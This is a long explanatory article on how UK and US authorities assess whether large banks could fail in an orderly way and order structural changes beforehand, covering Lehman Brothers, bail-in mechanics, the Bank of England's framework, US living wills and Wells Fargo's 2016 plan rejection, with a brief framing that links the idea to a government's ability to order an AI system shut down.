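# Resolvability assessments and regulator-ordered structural changes before failure, in banking and for AI shutdown

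## Why authorities plan for a bank's failure while the bank is healthy

In a resolvability assessment, an authority judges whether a bank that is still operating normally could fail without serious harm to its depositors, its customers or the wider financial system. If the authority finds an obstacle, it can require the bank to issue a different kind of debt, move a business from one legal entity to another, or rewrite contracts and rebuild data systems. Most of these powers date from the years after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when governments found that they had no orderly way to close a very large financial firm. The powers belong mainly to the Bank of England in the UK, and to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and deals with failed banks, in the US.

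The approach is also relevant to artificial intelligence. A government may one day order a developer to stop running an advanced AI system, and the order will achieve little if nobody has made sure beforehand that the developer can carry it out.

### What goes wrong in an ordinary bankruptcy

When a company cannot pay its debts, a court normally freezes creditors' claims while the assets are added up, and the creditors then share them in an order set by law. Most of a bank's creditors cannot tolerate this process as a furniture maker's suppliers can, because they include everyone with a current account, and the court would be freezing the money they use for wages and rent. They know this, so those who can withdraw their money do so at the first sign of trouble, and these withdrawals can cause a doubtful bank to fail within days.

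Lehman Brothers is the standard example of a bank failing without a plan. The New York investment bank filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (2014), by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York economists Fleming and Sarkar, reports that it had 209 registered subsidiaries and that its insolvency involved more than eighty legal jurisdictions. Lehman had hired bankruptcy lawyers only five days before filing, partly because managers thought that planning for bankruptcy would cause it. A longer article by Fleming and Sarkar under the same title counts more than 900,000 derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) at the firm. US law exempts such contracts from the freeze on claims in bankruptcy, so counterparties could terminate theirs, and many did within weeks. Some did not know which Lehman subsidiary owed them money.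 The examiner in the case reported that the abrupt filing had cost the estate as much as $75 billion. A contrary view is that counterparties had overstated their claims and the estate ultimately lost little on its derivatives.

How much Lehman's creditors and customers got back, and when, depended on which part of the group they had dealt with. Outside creditors of the parent and its affiliates had recovered about 31 cents on the dollar after ten years, or 21 to 26 cents after adjusting for the delay, according to *Creditor Recovery in Lehman's Bankruptcy* (2019), a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. The London arm paid its creditors in full, but the process ended only on 8 October 2025, seventeen years after it began, according to the final report of its administrators at PwC (2025). Customers of the US brokerage also recovered everything, and SIPC (2022), the body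 that protects customers of failed brokers, reports that most had their claims satisfied within weeks. The brokerage had stayed open for a further week by borrowing from the Federal Reserve, which gave Barclays time to buy most of it. So one part of Lehman had something like an orderly failure, though the authorities had to improvise it.

The damage went well beyond Lehman's creditors. Credit dried up even for borrowers with good collateral, and that autumn the US economy shrank at the fastest pace since quarterly records began in 1947, according to Money and Banking's *Financial Crisis the Endgame*. Lehman's share of the damage is hard to separate from that of a crisis already a year old, but officials were unwilling to risk another such failure. When the insurer AIG came close to collapse a day later, the Federal Reserve lent it the money to survive. In remarks that Wrightson reproduces,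 Fed chairman Ben Bernanke argued the following April that AIG's collapse would have carried risks at least as great as Lehman's.

Experts still dispute whether the government could have rescued Lehman too. A PBS opinion piece, *Six years after Lehman, debating Fed independence and bank insolvency*, cites an unnamed official who called the choice political, not legal. Either way, the options in September 2008 were bankruptcy or public money. *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, from Money and Banking, says that neither policymakers nor the courts had the tools to resolve such a firm quickly. The "too big to fail" problem is that a bailout keeps the bank open but leaves taxpayers with the losses, and investors who expect another rescue have less reason to care how much risk a large bank takes.

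### Resolution and its tools

Resolution is the process by which an authority deals with a failing bank outside ordinary insolvency, so that essential services continue and investors bear the losses. In recovery, by contrast, the bank saves itself, for instance by raising capital or selling a business. The essential services, known as critical functions, include payments, deposit-taking and anything else whose interruption would harm the wider economy. Keeping them running is the first of seven objectives in HM Treasury's *Banking Act 2009* (2020), the code of practice for the British regime. The Bank of England may step in only when a bank is failing or likely to fail, nothing else is reasonably likely to rescue it, and intervention is necessary in the public interest.

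A simple balance sheet shows how the main tools work. A hypothetical bank has assets of 100, mostly loans. It owes 80 to depositors and 12 to holders of its long-term bonds, which leaves shareholders with 8 of equity. The bank then loses 10 on bad loans.

| | Healthy | After a loss of 10 | After a bail-in | After a bailout of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Deposits | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
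| Bonds | 12 | 12 | 2 | 12 |
| Equity | 8 | −2 | 8 | 8 |

After the loss, the bank owes 92 and has assets worth 90. In a bail-in, the authority cancels the old shares, writes off 2 of the bonds and converts another 8 into new shares. The bondholders now own the bank, the depositors still have their 80, and the bank again has 8 of equity without anyone paying in new money. A government could restore the same equity by paying in 10, but taxpayers would then cover the loss even though the bondholders had earned interest for taking that risk.

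The authority can instead transfer the business to a buyer. Suppose a rival takes over the 80 of deposits and 80 of sound assets. The other 10 of assets stay in the failed bank for the bondholders, who are owed 12 and so lose 2, as they did in the bail-in. If no buyer is ready, a bridge bank, a temporary bank controlled by the authority, can hold the same deposits and assets until one is found. British law also allows for a vehicle to manage the failed bank's assets and for temporary public ownership.

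Customers tend to leave a bridge bank while the authority looks for a buyer. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025), Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, likened bridge banks to a melting ice cube. He argued that the best outcome for a large regional bank is generally a sale over the weekend of its failure.

A weekend sale is rarely realistic for the largest banks because few buyers are big enough. Many of these groups have a parent company with operating subsidiaries in several countries. The usual strategy for them is single point of entry, in which only the parent enters resolution or bankruptcy. The parent absorbs the subsidiaries' losses, typically by cancelling debts they owe it, and its own shareholders and bondholders bear the cost. The subsidiaries, which hold the deposits and make the payments, stay open. If this works, it avoids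 the separate insolvency proceedings in each country that followed Lehman's failure.

### What cannot wait until the weekend

An authority that takes over a bank on a Friday evening wants the bank or its successor to be open on Monday morning. The weekend is long enough to sign a sale or cancel some shares if everything the authority needs is already in place.

If the bank in the example had never issued bonds and owed 92 to depositors, the loss of 10 would leave the depositors 2 short, and a legal power to bail in bondholders would be useless. The bank could not sell 12 of bonds on the Saturday either, because no investor would buy a bond that the authority was about to write down on the Sunday. Authorities therefore set minimum amounts of loss-absorbing debt years ahead, so that enough is already in place if the bank fails.

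The same holds for the way a group fits together. Lehman's parent had guaranteed some of its subsidiaries' debts, and the parent's creditors went to court to claim part of the subsidiaries' assets because of those guarantees. The guarantees were an impediment, as was the confusion over which subsidiary owed what. An impediment is a feature of a firm's structure, funding or operations that would obstruct its resolution. To remove one, a bank may have to renegotiate thousands of contracts, obtain new licences or move staff and computer systems from one company to another. Such work takes months at best and often years, so the bank has to do it before it fails. A structural requirement is an authority's instruction to make such changes in advance. Resolvability is the extent to which resolution of a given firm would be feasible and credible if it failed.

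A bank has two reasons not to prepare for its own failure voluntarily. The first, which Lehman's managers gave, is that visible preparation may frighten the lenders it depends on. Requiring every large bank to prepare in calm times mostly removes this problem, because preparation no longer shows which bank is in trouble. The second is that the bank pays for the reorganisation, while much of the benefit goes to depositors, other banks and taxpayers.

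### The international standard and who does what

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, adopted a common standard for resolution regimes in October 2011, and G20 leaders endorsed it at Cannes that November. The current edition, the FSB's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), sets out twelve features that every country's regime should have, including recovery and resolution planning and regular resolvability assessments. The aim is to resolve a firm without exposing taxpayers to loss, while keeping its vital functions running. Shareholders and creditors bear the losses, as they would in insolvency. The FSB's *Effective Resolution Regimes and Policies* states the same principle. The standard has no legal force of its own, so each country writes its own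 law, and countries have divided the work quite differently.

In the UK, the Bank of England decides on a preferred strategy for each firm, draws up the resolution plan and would carry it out, after consulting the Treasury, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. The banks must make sure their plans could be carried out. Under the Bank of England's Resolvability Assessment Framework, banks with at least £100 billion of retail deposits assess their own preparations and publish a summary, and the Bank of England then publishes its view of each bank's preparations.

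In the US, the firms write the plans, under two separate regimes. The first applies to holding companies, the parents of banking groups. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires them to explain to the Federal Reserve and the FDIC how they could go through bankruptcy in a "rapid and orderly" way. According to GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, this means within a reasonable time and in a way that substantially reduces the risk to US financial stability. Regulators call these documents resolution plans or living wills. GAO counted 79 companies required to file them. The agencies' latest joint review covered the eight largest and most complex US banking groups and 56 foreign ones, according to the Federal Reserve Board's May announcement, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026).

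Authorities plan for bankruptcy, even though it went badly for Lehman, because they think a firm with the right structure and funding could go through it safely. Congress also provided a fallback, the Orderly Liquidation Authority, which lets the Treasury Secretary put the FDIC in charge of a failing financial company if bankruptcy would seriously damage US financial stability and no private solution is available. The Secretary must first consult the President and have the recommendation of two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and, for most banking groups, two-thirds of the FDIC's board.

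The second regime covers the insured bank, the subsidiary that takes the deposits. US law bars these banks from bankruptcy. The FDIC resolves them instead, and it alone receives their submissions. The FDIC's *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More* (2024) requires full plans from banks of that size or larger and shorter informational filings from banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets.

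In June, the FDIC announced a proposal to cut back this second regime in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Amend the Rule Requiring Resolution Submissions* (2026). According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), the threshold would rise to $100 billion, which would exempt 16 of the 48 banks the rule now covers. Banks would no longer have to set out a resolution strategy or a failure scenario, and the FDIC would stop grading submissions for credibility. It has already waived the filings due in 2027. Freshfields' *FDIC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Bank Resolution Planning Requirements* (2026) notes that the holding company regime stays as it is for now, although the FDIC is considering reforms there too.

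Hill defends the change by arguing that the FDIC and the bidders will decide how a regional bank is sold at the time, whatever the bank wrote in a plan years before. That is a fair objection to long hypothetical narratives, and the proposal keeps a good deal of practical preparation. Banks would still have to map their computer systems, name their key staff and report the hour when payments can be stopped each day. In the EU and the UK, the authorities already write the plans themselves, using information from the banks. But the proposal would also end a bank's duty to identify the obstacles to separating it from its parent and affiliates. The bank would only have to describe how it relies on them, and the FDIC would have to find the obstacles itself.

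## How an authority judges whether a firm could fail in an orderly way

An authority has to think through a hypothetical failure to find the obstacles to a bank's resolution. The Bank of England judges its own strategy for each bank, while the US agencies judge the firm's plan. Authorities in both countries use the words "credible" and "shortcoming", but with slightly different meanings.

### The four stages of the British test

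Under *The Bank Recovery and Resolution (No. 2) Order 2014* (2014), a bank is resolvable if the Bank of England concludes that putting it through insolvency or resolution would be feasible and credible. The process must avoid, as far as possible, any significant harm to the UK financial system or interruption of the bank's critical functions. A policy statement from the Bank of England (2024) divides the assessment into four consecutive stages, which the Bank normally repeats every year. Much of the detail comes from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1075* (2016), which the UK kept, with changes, after leaving the EU.

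The authority first considers whether the bank could go through ordinary insolvency, because a bank that can do so safely needs no special treatment. It assesses whether a sudden closure would upset markets or payment systems, raise other banks' borrowing costs or cut households and businesses off from services they need. If the damage looks tolerable, the authority checks whether a liquidation would work in practice. That depends largely on deposit insurance, since the insurer has to repay depositors quickly and needs a reliable list of who is owed what. A bank whose records systems cannot separate insured balances from uninsured ones would fail this check, even if its closure would do little damage to others.

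If insolvency would be unsuitable, the authority chooses a preferred strategy, such as a bail-in or a transfer to a buyer. For a group of companies, it also decides whether to step in at one point or several. Single point of entry suits a group whose parent has issued most of the loss-absorbing debt and whose subsidiaries share cash management and computer systems. Multiple point of entry, in which authorities resolve several parts of the group separately, suits a group with two or more parts that borrow in their own names and could operate independently. The Bank of England's *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2024) lists six of the eight major British banks under single point of entry and two, HSBC and Santander UK, under multiple point of entry.

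In the third stage, the authority tests feasibility, meaning whether it could carry out the chosen strategy in the time available. The European Commission's regulation groups the possible impediments under structure and operations, financial resources, information, cross-border issues and law. For instance, a subsidiary may depend on a sister company's computer system, or the bank may take too long to value its assets. Foreign courts may not recognise a write-down of debt issued under their own law. The authority also has to consider the reorganisation that follows the first weekend, because a bank that receives new capital but keeps the same bad business will soon need rescuing again.

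At the fourth stage, credibility, the authority assumes the strategy works as designed and considers how it would affect market confidence, payment and settlement systems, other financial firms and the real economy. The British wording, in the FCA's *Article 32 Assessment of credibility of a resolution strategy*, closely follows the list for insolvency at the first stage.

The bail-in of the hypothetical bank with 12 of bonds took 10 from the bondholders. It was feasible if the law allowed it and the bank's records were in order. But if most of the bondholders were other banks with little capital to spare, the bail-in could push several of them towards failure, and a government might well prefer to pay for a rescue. The strategy would then be feasible but not credible. A sale, by contrast, might harm nobody but not be feasible, because the bank needs three months to separate its customer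 records. When a strategy is not feasible or not credible, the authority can revise it and assess it again, or have the bank remove the obstacle.

### Planning without a rescue

When the Bank of England assesses whether a bank could fail in an orderly way, it may not assume that the bank will receive extraordinary public financial support, emergency central bank loans, or other central bank loans on unusual terms. Without this rule the test would mean little, because a large enough government payment can make almost any failure orderly. In 2007–08, the UK government used £137 billion of public funds to stabilise the banks while protecting their shareholders and investors, according to the Bank of England's *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2022). The Bank of England must also consider failure both in calm conditions and in a wider crisis, when buyers and lenders would be scarce.

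The rule limits what the authority may assume in the assessment, but it does not stop anyone from helping when a bank fails. The Bank of England has a facility for lending to banks in resolution against a wide range of collateral. Its 2024 assessment cited the bank failures of 2023 as proof that such public lending is a core part of an effective regime. This lending does not cover losses, but a bail-in would probably need it, because depositors may keep withdrawing money even after the bank's capital is restored. As a last resort, the government can also decide to use public funds to stabilise a failed bank. A bank that passes the test therefore has a plan that does not depend on public money, but the authorities might still use some.

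### Three outcomes and eight barriers

The statutory test gives a bank little guidance on what it should build. The Bank of England's Resolvability Assessment Framework is more specific. It sets three outcomes that a bank must achieve and groups eight barriers to resolvability under them. Each barrier has its own policy.

| Outcome | Barriers to overcome |
|---|---|
| Adequate financial resources | Loss-absorbing debt; valuations; funding in resolution |
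| Continuity and restructuring | Continuity of financial contracts; continuity of operations; access to payment, clearing and settlement systems; restructuring planning |
| Co-ordination and communication | Management, governance and communication |

Valuation is on the list because the authority cannot decide how much debt to write off until somebody has estimated the losses. Funding in resolution mainly requires the bank to be able to predict how much cash it will need, in which currencies and in which subsidiaries. The list is not exhaustive, and banks must look for further barriers in their own structure or business.

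The Bank of England's resolvability framework applies to banks that it would resolve instead of putting into insolvency. These typically have more than £25 billion in assets, according to *Testing times require time for testing*, a July speech by Ruth Smith (2026), who heads the Bank's Resolution Directorate. Banks with a bail-in strategy must meet more requirements than banks that the authority expects to transfer, including having enough resources to restore their capital and being able to plan a restructuring. The Prudential Regulation Authority recently doubled the threshold for reporting and publishing from £50 billion to £100 billion, so older descriptions of the framework give the lower figure. The Bank of England also assesses mid-tier banks below the threshold, but they do not have to report publicly.

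A major bank sends its full self-assessment to the Prudential Regulation Authority, and one senior manager is formally responsible for it. Investors can use the bank's published summary and the Bank of England's findings to judge what they might lose if the bank failed, which gives the bank a reason to fix any published weaknesses.

The Bank of England describes resolvability as "a spectrum, not a binary judgement", and it grades a bank's particular weaknesses rather than passing or failing the bank. The mildest grade is an "area for further enhancement". A "shortcoming" may complicate a resolution unnecessarily, while a "deficiency" or a "substantive impediment" is likely to obstruct one. A substantive impediment also starts the legal process that can end in an order to change the bank. Treating resolvability as a spectrum is slightly at odds with the 2014 Order, under which a bank either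 counts as resolvable or does not. Smith said that the more established banks "are resolvable", but added that this did not mean their work was finished.

### From reading reports to timed tests

The first round, which ended in June 2022, was largely a desk review of what the eight major banks had built and how they had checked that it would work. Officials found shortcomings at three banks and areas for further enhancement at six, but nothing more serious. Forecasting cash needs and planning a restructuring were the weakest areas across the sector. The Bank of England concluded that a major UK bank could enter resolution safely and stay open.

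In the second round, which ended in August 2024, officials also tested some of the banks' preparations, concentrating on adequate financial resources. Among other things, they examined whether banks could identify the debt available for a bail-in, bring in independent valuers at short notice and update their cash forecasts quickly. The Bank of England reported that this closer work had uncovered new issues, but that none were likely to impede a resolution. It found a shortcoming at one bank and areas for further enhancement at five. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England confident in UK banks crisis plans* (2024) names the five as Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Standard Chartered and Virgin Money.

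The third round is under way, and the Bank of England will publish the findings on 10 June 2027. It covers the banks' progress on all three outcomes, with detailed tests of continuity and restructuring. *Preparations for the third Resolvability Assessment Framework (RAF) assessment* (Smith, 2026), a letter to the banks' finance chiefs, sets out these tests, which are timed.

| What the bank must produce | Time allowed |
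|---|---|
| Details of its financial contracts | 48 hours |
| Data on every liability that a bail-in might cover | 48 hours |
| A ranked list of credible ways to restructure the business | 2 weeks |
| A first estimate of the range of debt to write down | 4 weeks |
| A detailed plan for one or more of the restructuring options | 4 weeks |
| A draft contract to keep services running between parts of the group that the restructuring would separate | 1 week |
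| Evidence behind a sample of the information in that contract | 1 week |
| An updated range for the write-down, which takes account of the restructuring | 4 weeks |

For the first time, a single failure scenario links the tests. Banks may write the scenario themselves, within limits. The economic stress must be at least about as severe as in the Bank of England's 2025 stress test, and the bank's reputation must suffer from the start. The bank's attempts at recovery raise little or no money, and at least one severe and persistent outflow of cash then contributes to its failure. Banks should also consider complications such as staff shortages and computer failures.

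A bank that writes its own scenario and receives the list of tests months ahead has an easier time than one in a real crisis, but the Bank of England has kept parts of the exercise unpredictable. It chooses the date for the liability data, which cannot be the end of a month, when many banks would be preparing figures anyway. It also chooses which restructuring options the bank has to plan in detail, and it intends to pick challenging ones. The check of the bail-in is less demanding. Officials read each bank's instructions for carrying one out and go through them with the bank in meetings.

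Smith argued in July that realistic tests should have a time limit, run from beginning to end and involve the people who would make the decisions. Banks that had held such exercises tended to do better in the assessments. This may be because practice helps, or because well-run banks are more likely to practise. Major banks will have to present their own testing plans after the third round, and the Bank of England does not expect a fourth before 2029–30.

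### The American test

Under section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act, a holding company's plan fails if the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly determine that it is "not credible" or "would not facilitate an orderly resolution" in bankruptcy. "Credible" here describes the plan as a whole. Unlike the UK process, the US process has no separate stage at which the authority assumes that the strategy has worked and then considers the damage to others. The agencies consider financial stability because it is part of the definition of an orderly resolution.

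The agencies' rules distinguish two grades of weakness in a plan. A deficiency is a weakness that the agencies jointly judge could undermine the plan's feasibility. A shortcoming raises questions about feasibility, but at least one agency does not consider it a deficiency, so a weakness on which the agencies disagree counts as a shortcoming. Only a deficiency can lead to restrictions on the firm's business and eventually to forced sales.

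In June 2024, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve disagreed about how serious a weakness in Citigroup's plan was. They had reviewed the 2023 plans of the eight largest US banking groups and found weaknesses in how Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase would wind down their derivatives. Citigroup had trouble calculating the resources it would need under conditions different from those in its plan. The FDIC considered this a deficiency, but the Federal Reserve considered it a shortcoming, so Citigroup received the less serious finding, a shortcoming. The bank had to address the weakness but did not face the process that follows a failed plan.

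Eight years earlier, in April 2016, Citigroup's plan was the only one of eight that neither agency considered a failure. The agencies jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Wells Fargo later failed to correct all its deficiencies in time. The FDIC alone would have rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone would have rejected Morgan Stanley's. Requiring both agencies to agree makes a bank less vulnerable to one agency's mistake or excessive zeal, but it also lets one agency block a finding that the other thinks serious, as each did in 2016.

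### A decade of results

Grades have improved in both Britain and the United States. The two countries' entries below are not directly comparable, and the Bank of England warns against comparing even its own findings across banks, because each bank has a different business and strategy.

| Date | Banks assessed | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016, US | Eight largest US groups | Joint deficiencies at Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo |
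| June 2022, UK | Eight major UK banks | Shortcomings at three banks; areas for further enhancement at six |
| June 2024, US | Eight largest US groups | Shortcomings at Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase; the FDIC alone saw a deficiency at Citigroup |
| August 2024, UK | Eight major UK banks | A shortcoming at one bank; areas for further enhancement at Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Standard Chartered and Virgin Money |
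| May 2026, US | Eight largest US groups and 56 foreign groups | No shortcomings or deficiencies |
| September 2026, US | 15 other large groups | No deficiencies; ungraded doubts about American Express |

In May 2026 the Federal Reserve Board also announced that all four banks had dealt with the derivatives weaknesses in their 2023 plans. The September letters concerned five domestic and ten foreign groups, which had submitted their plans the previous October (Federal Reserve, 2025).

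### Better banks or gentler assessors

The banks have probably improved. They have had more than a decade to work on the same list of problems, and the agencies have told them to fix particular ones. The British results are stronger evidence, because the number of banks with shortcomings fell from three to one even as the scrutiny became closer. The assessor added tests that uncovered new issues, which suggests that it took the assessment seriously.

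But the new issues also show how much a result depends on the method, because the 2022 desk review had missed them, or at least had not turned them into actions for the banks. The 2024 tests covered only financial resources, and the Bank of England acknowledged that it had done more work on some outcomes than on others. The lack of serious findings on continuity and restructuring is therefore weaker evidence until the third round is complete. The assessment also does not cover whether the authorities themselves are ready, and for international banks it assumes that authorities in different countries will co-operate as intended.

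A gentler assessor is harder to rule out in the US. *A lighter supervisory touch but not a lower bar* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, reports that at least some of the largest US banks had received a shortcoming in every earlier round. The firm credits the banks with working consistently on previous feedback, including by practising how to speed up asset sales and delay payments that could wait. It also links the agencies' restraint to the Trump administration's deregulation and a shortage of staff. When the agencies decided that the derivatives weaknesses were gone, they relied partly on confirmation from the banks' own risk managers and internal auditors. The plans were also targeted submissions on selected subjects. The next full plans are due in 2027, when the agencies expect to do more testing.

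Regulators can have serious doubts about a firm's plan that its grade doesn't show, as they did with American Express. The company's *Resolution Plan* (2025) describes strategies that, in the company's view, would allow it to be resolved without extraordinary government support or disruption to US financial stability. Sanneh's *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* (2026), in American Banker, reports that the agencies saw "significant uncertainty" about the plan's feasibility but issued no deficiency. They did not call the problem a shortcoming either, although they define a shortcoming as a weakness that raises questions about feasibility. The company received an individual letter, while the Federal Reserve's *Agency Feedback Letters for 2026* (2026) lists a template letter for other large banks with plans due at the same time.

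Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks and has a seat on the FDIC's board, voted against that letter for a different reason. *OCC Comptroller Gould Votes Against Resolution Plan Feedback for American Express* (2026) reports his complaint that the agencies told the company to address significant concerns without detailing them or explaining what would happen if it did not. He argued that the changes most likely to protect the company would be costly and inappropriate for its business. He also thinks regulators have pushed banks too far towards structuring themselves to fail. His point about fairness is strong, since a company can hardly repair a weakness that nobody has described to it, but it is a better argument against vague feedback than against assessing the company at all.

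The UK has also eased its regime by doubling the reporting threshold, lengthening the gaps between rounds and dropping some reporting templates. For mid-tier banks, the Bank of England replaced a test planned for 2026 with guidance on an exercise the banks can run themselves. Smith presents these changes as a sign that the banks' preparations have matured, and it makes sense to spend less time on a bank that has repeatedly shown it is prepared. But Smith also notes in the February letter that effective resolution arrangements helped the Bank's Financial Policy Committee lower its benchmark for capital across the banking system. If the assessments are too generous, banks may therefore end up with less capital to prevent a failure as well as poorer preparations for one.

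Gould (2026) doubts that even an honest good grade means much. Explaining his abstention from the FDIC's vote in May, he argued that the failure of one of the largest banks will "almost certainly not" follow its plan, and that regulators should stop adding requirements for every way it might diverge. He is probably right about the plans, since nobody can know years ahead which business will lose the money or which buyers will have cash. His scepticism about further testing of banks' capabilities is less convincing, because a bank that can list its liabilities within 48 hours can give the authority that list whether or not the failure follows the plan.

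## The powers to order changes and how they have been used

British and American authorities can both force a bank to deal with a serious obstacle to its resolution. The Bank of England can order a particular change, such as moving the bank's payments business into a separate company. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC instead tell a bank what is wrong with its resolution plan and, if the bank fails to fix it, can restrict its business until it does. They cannot order the bank to sell assets until the problem has gone unfixed for two more years.

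### The British procedure

Section 3A of the Banking Act 2009 lets the Bank of England give directions to any UK-authorised bank or investment firm, and to its UK holding company and authorised financial subsidiaries. The process usually starts with a resolvability assessment. If officials find a substantive impediment, *The Bank Recovery and Resolution (No. 2) Order 2014* requires the Bank of England to notify the bank in writing, describe the impediment and give its reasons.

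The bank then has four months to propose its own remedy, with a timetable, or two weeks if it has fallen below its minimum for loss-absorbing debt. It is sensible to let the bank go first because its staff know which systems and contracts would be easiest to change. If the bank proposes no remedy or an inadequate one, the Bank of England "must" issue a direction. The regulator has to explain in the direction why the bank's proposal would not work and how the measures it is ordering would. The bank has one month from the date of the direction to submit a plan for carrying out those measures.

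Suppose a bank's payments run on a computer system that belongs to a sister company, and the Bank of England notifies the bank of this impediment on 1 March. The bank has until the end of June to respond, and offers to write a manual for its staff. The Bank of England considers this for a month, rejects it and directs the bank on 1 August to sign a service contract that would stay in force if either company failed. The bank submits its plan at the end of August. By then six months have passed without an appeal, and the bank may not have started negotiating the contract.

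For a banking group, the Bank of England makes the first proposal. It sends the UK parent a report that analyses the impediments, suggests remedies and assesses their effect on the group's business. The parent has the same four months, or two weeks, to comment and offer an alternative. The Bank of England then either approves the alternative, with or without changes, or specifies its own measures.

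According to its 2024 policy statement, the Bank of England can also issue a direction without a resolvability assessment, for instance when a bank is close to failure and an obstacle would hinder its resolution. It can make a direction take effect immediately if it reasonably considers this necessary. An urgent direction might get the authority a missing list of contracts, but it could not make investors buy a failing bank's bonds.

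### Twelve kinds of order

The Banking Act lists twelve kinds of direction, which fall into four groups.

| Group | What the Bank of England can require a bank to do |
|---|---|
| Funding | Amend an agreement on financial support within the group, or consider whether it needs one; hold a minimum amount of capital and loss-absorbing debt; issue or keep particular kinds of that debt; try to renegotiate debt contracts so that a write-down would be valid under the law governing them |
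| Legal structure | Change its legal or operational structure so that critical functions can be separated from the rest; set up a holding company |
| Operations | Sign service agreements that support critical functions; produce information that the authority would need in a resolution |
| Limits on business | Cap its exposures to individual borrowers and in total; sell particular assets; stop or restrict particular activities; stop or restrict the development of new or existing businesses |

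The list is not exhaustive. The policy statement gives other examples of problems that might lead to a direction. One is valuation systems that are too slow for a resolution. Another is a parent's loans to its subsidiaries that do not rank behind the subsidiaries' other debts, because the subsidiaries' losses may then not reach the parent, where the authority plans to deal with them.

Most of the funding, structural and operational orders change how a bank is arranged but not which businesses it has. Limits on business can shrink the bank or stop it growing, so they are likely to meet more resistance. When a bank has several impediments, the Bank of England expects it to fix the most material ones first. If many banks share a problem, the Bank of England can direct a whole class of them at once, or the Prudential Regulation Authority can write a general rule.

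### Proportionality, appeals and penalties

The Bank of England must show that its measures would deal with the impediment in a way that is proportionate to the burden on the bank. It must weigh the impediment's threat to financial stability against the measures' effect on the bank's business and soundness, on its ability to contribute to the economy, and on the wider market for financial services. It must also consult the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority and, where appropriate, its own Financial Policy Committee.

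In the example of the shared computer system, the Bank of England could end the dependence by ordering the group to merge the two companies or sell one of them. It would struggle to justify that order, because a durable service contract would achieve much the same result at a fraction of the cost. It would have a better case if such a contract had already failed in a test.

A bank can appeal to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court, against the finding that a substantive impediment exists, the rejection of its own proposal, or the direction itself. A direction normally takes effect only after the time for an appeal has run out or the courts have finally decided the case. This protects a bank from having to make a change, such as selling a subsidiary, that it could not undo if it won. But the impediment stays in place during the litigation, and a bank that expects to lose may appeal to gain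 time. The main safeguard against this is the power to make a direction effective immediately, although the Bank of England would need a good reason to use it on a healthy bank.

If a bank disobeys a direction, the Bank of England can publish a statement about the breach, impose a fine of any amount it considers appropriate, or order the bank to stop the conduct. It can also ban individuals from managing a bank, which may worry executives more than a fine that shareholders pay.

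### The American ladder

The US sanctions for holding companies are in section 381.9 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Failure to cure deficiencies on resubmission of a resolution plan*). They apply only after the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly find a deficiency in a company's plan and ask for a revised one.

If the company misses the deadline, or the agencies jointly decide that the revised plan does not fix the deficiency, the agencies may impose stricter requirements for capital, leverage (how much the company can borrow) or liquidity (cash and assets it can sell quickly). They may instead restrict the growth, activities or operations of the company or any of its subsidiaries. These measures end when the agencies jointly decide that a new revision has fixed the deficiency.

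If the company still has not produced an adequate plan two years after the agencies decided to impose the measures, the agencies may order it to sell assets or operations. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of the main US financial regulators, and jointly conclude that the sale is necessary for an orderly bankruptcy.

The American agencies have more discretion than the Bank of England. British law obliges the Bank of England to issue a direction once a bank has failed to deal with a substantive impediment, whereas the US agencies "may" act at each stage and must agree with each other every time. The US sanctions are also less direct. A higher capital requirement does not separate two computer systems, but it gives the bank a reason to separate them. This spares the agencies from designing the reorganisation, which the bank is probably better placed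 to do. If the bank chooses to accept the penalty, however, the obstacle remains for at least two years.

### Wells Fargo, 2016–17

Wells Fargo faced some of these escalating steps, which began with warnings. The FDIC's *Title I Resolution Plan Review Update* (2014) records that in August 2014 the agencies told the first eleven companies that had filed plans to act immediately on serious shortcomings. Wells Fargo filed on a later schedule, and the agencies sent it a separate letter that November, listing weaknesses and warning that they might reject its next plan if it did not make progress. They sent further guidance in February 2015.

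In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) jointly rejected the plan Wells Fargo had submitted the previous July. They credited the company with some progress, including holding more liquid assets and eliminating many legal entities since it bought Wachovia in 2008, but found three deficiencies.

The first deficiency concerned governance. The plan contained errors so serious that the company had to resubmit its financial figures. For example, the amount of liquid assets in the original projections was inconsistent with the assumption that the bank had failed. The agencies doubted that senior managers had checked the plan properly.

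The second was operational. Under the plan, the FDIC would put the main bank into a bridge bank and then split it into regional units for sale. But Wells Fargo had not finished identifying the shared services, such as technology, that each unit would need from the rest of the group, so a buyer might have acquired a regional bank that could not operate by itself. The agencies told the company to map these services to each business and region, and warned that it was not enough to say they were all somewhere within the bank and its subsidiaries.

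The third deficiency was in the company's criteria for deciding which legal entities to have and what each should do. The agencies thought the criteria were too vague to lead to any particular action. A separate set of commercial principles could also have overridden them, putting everyday business needs first.

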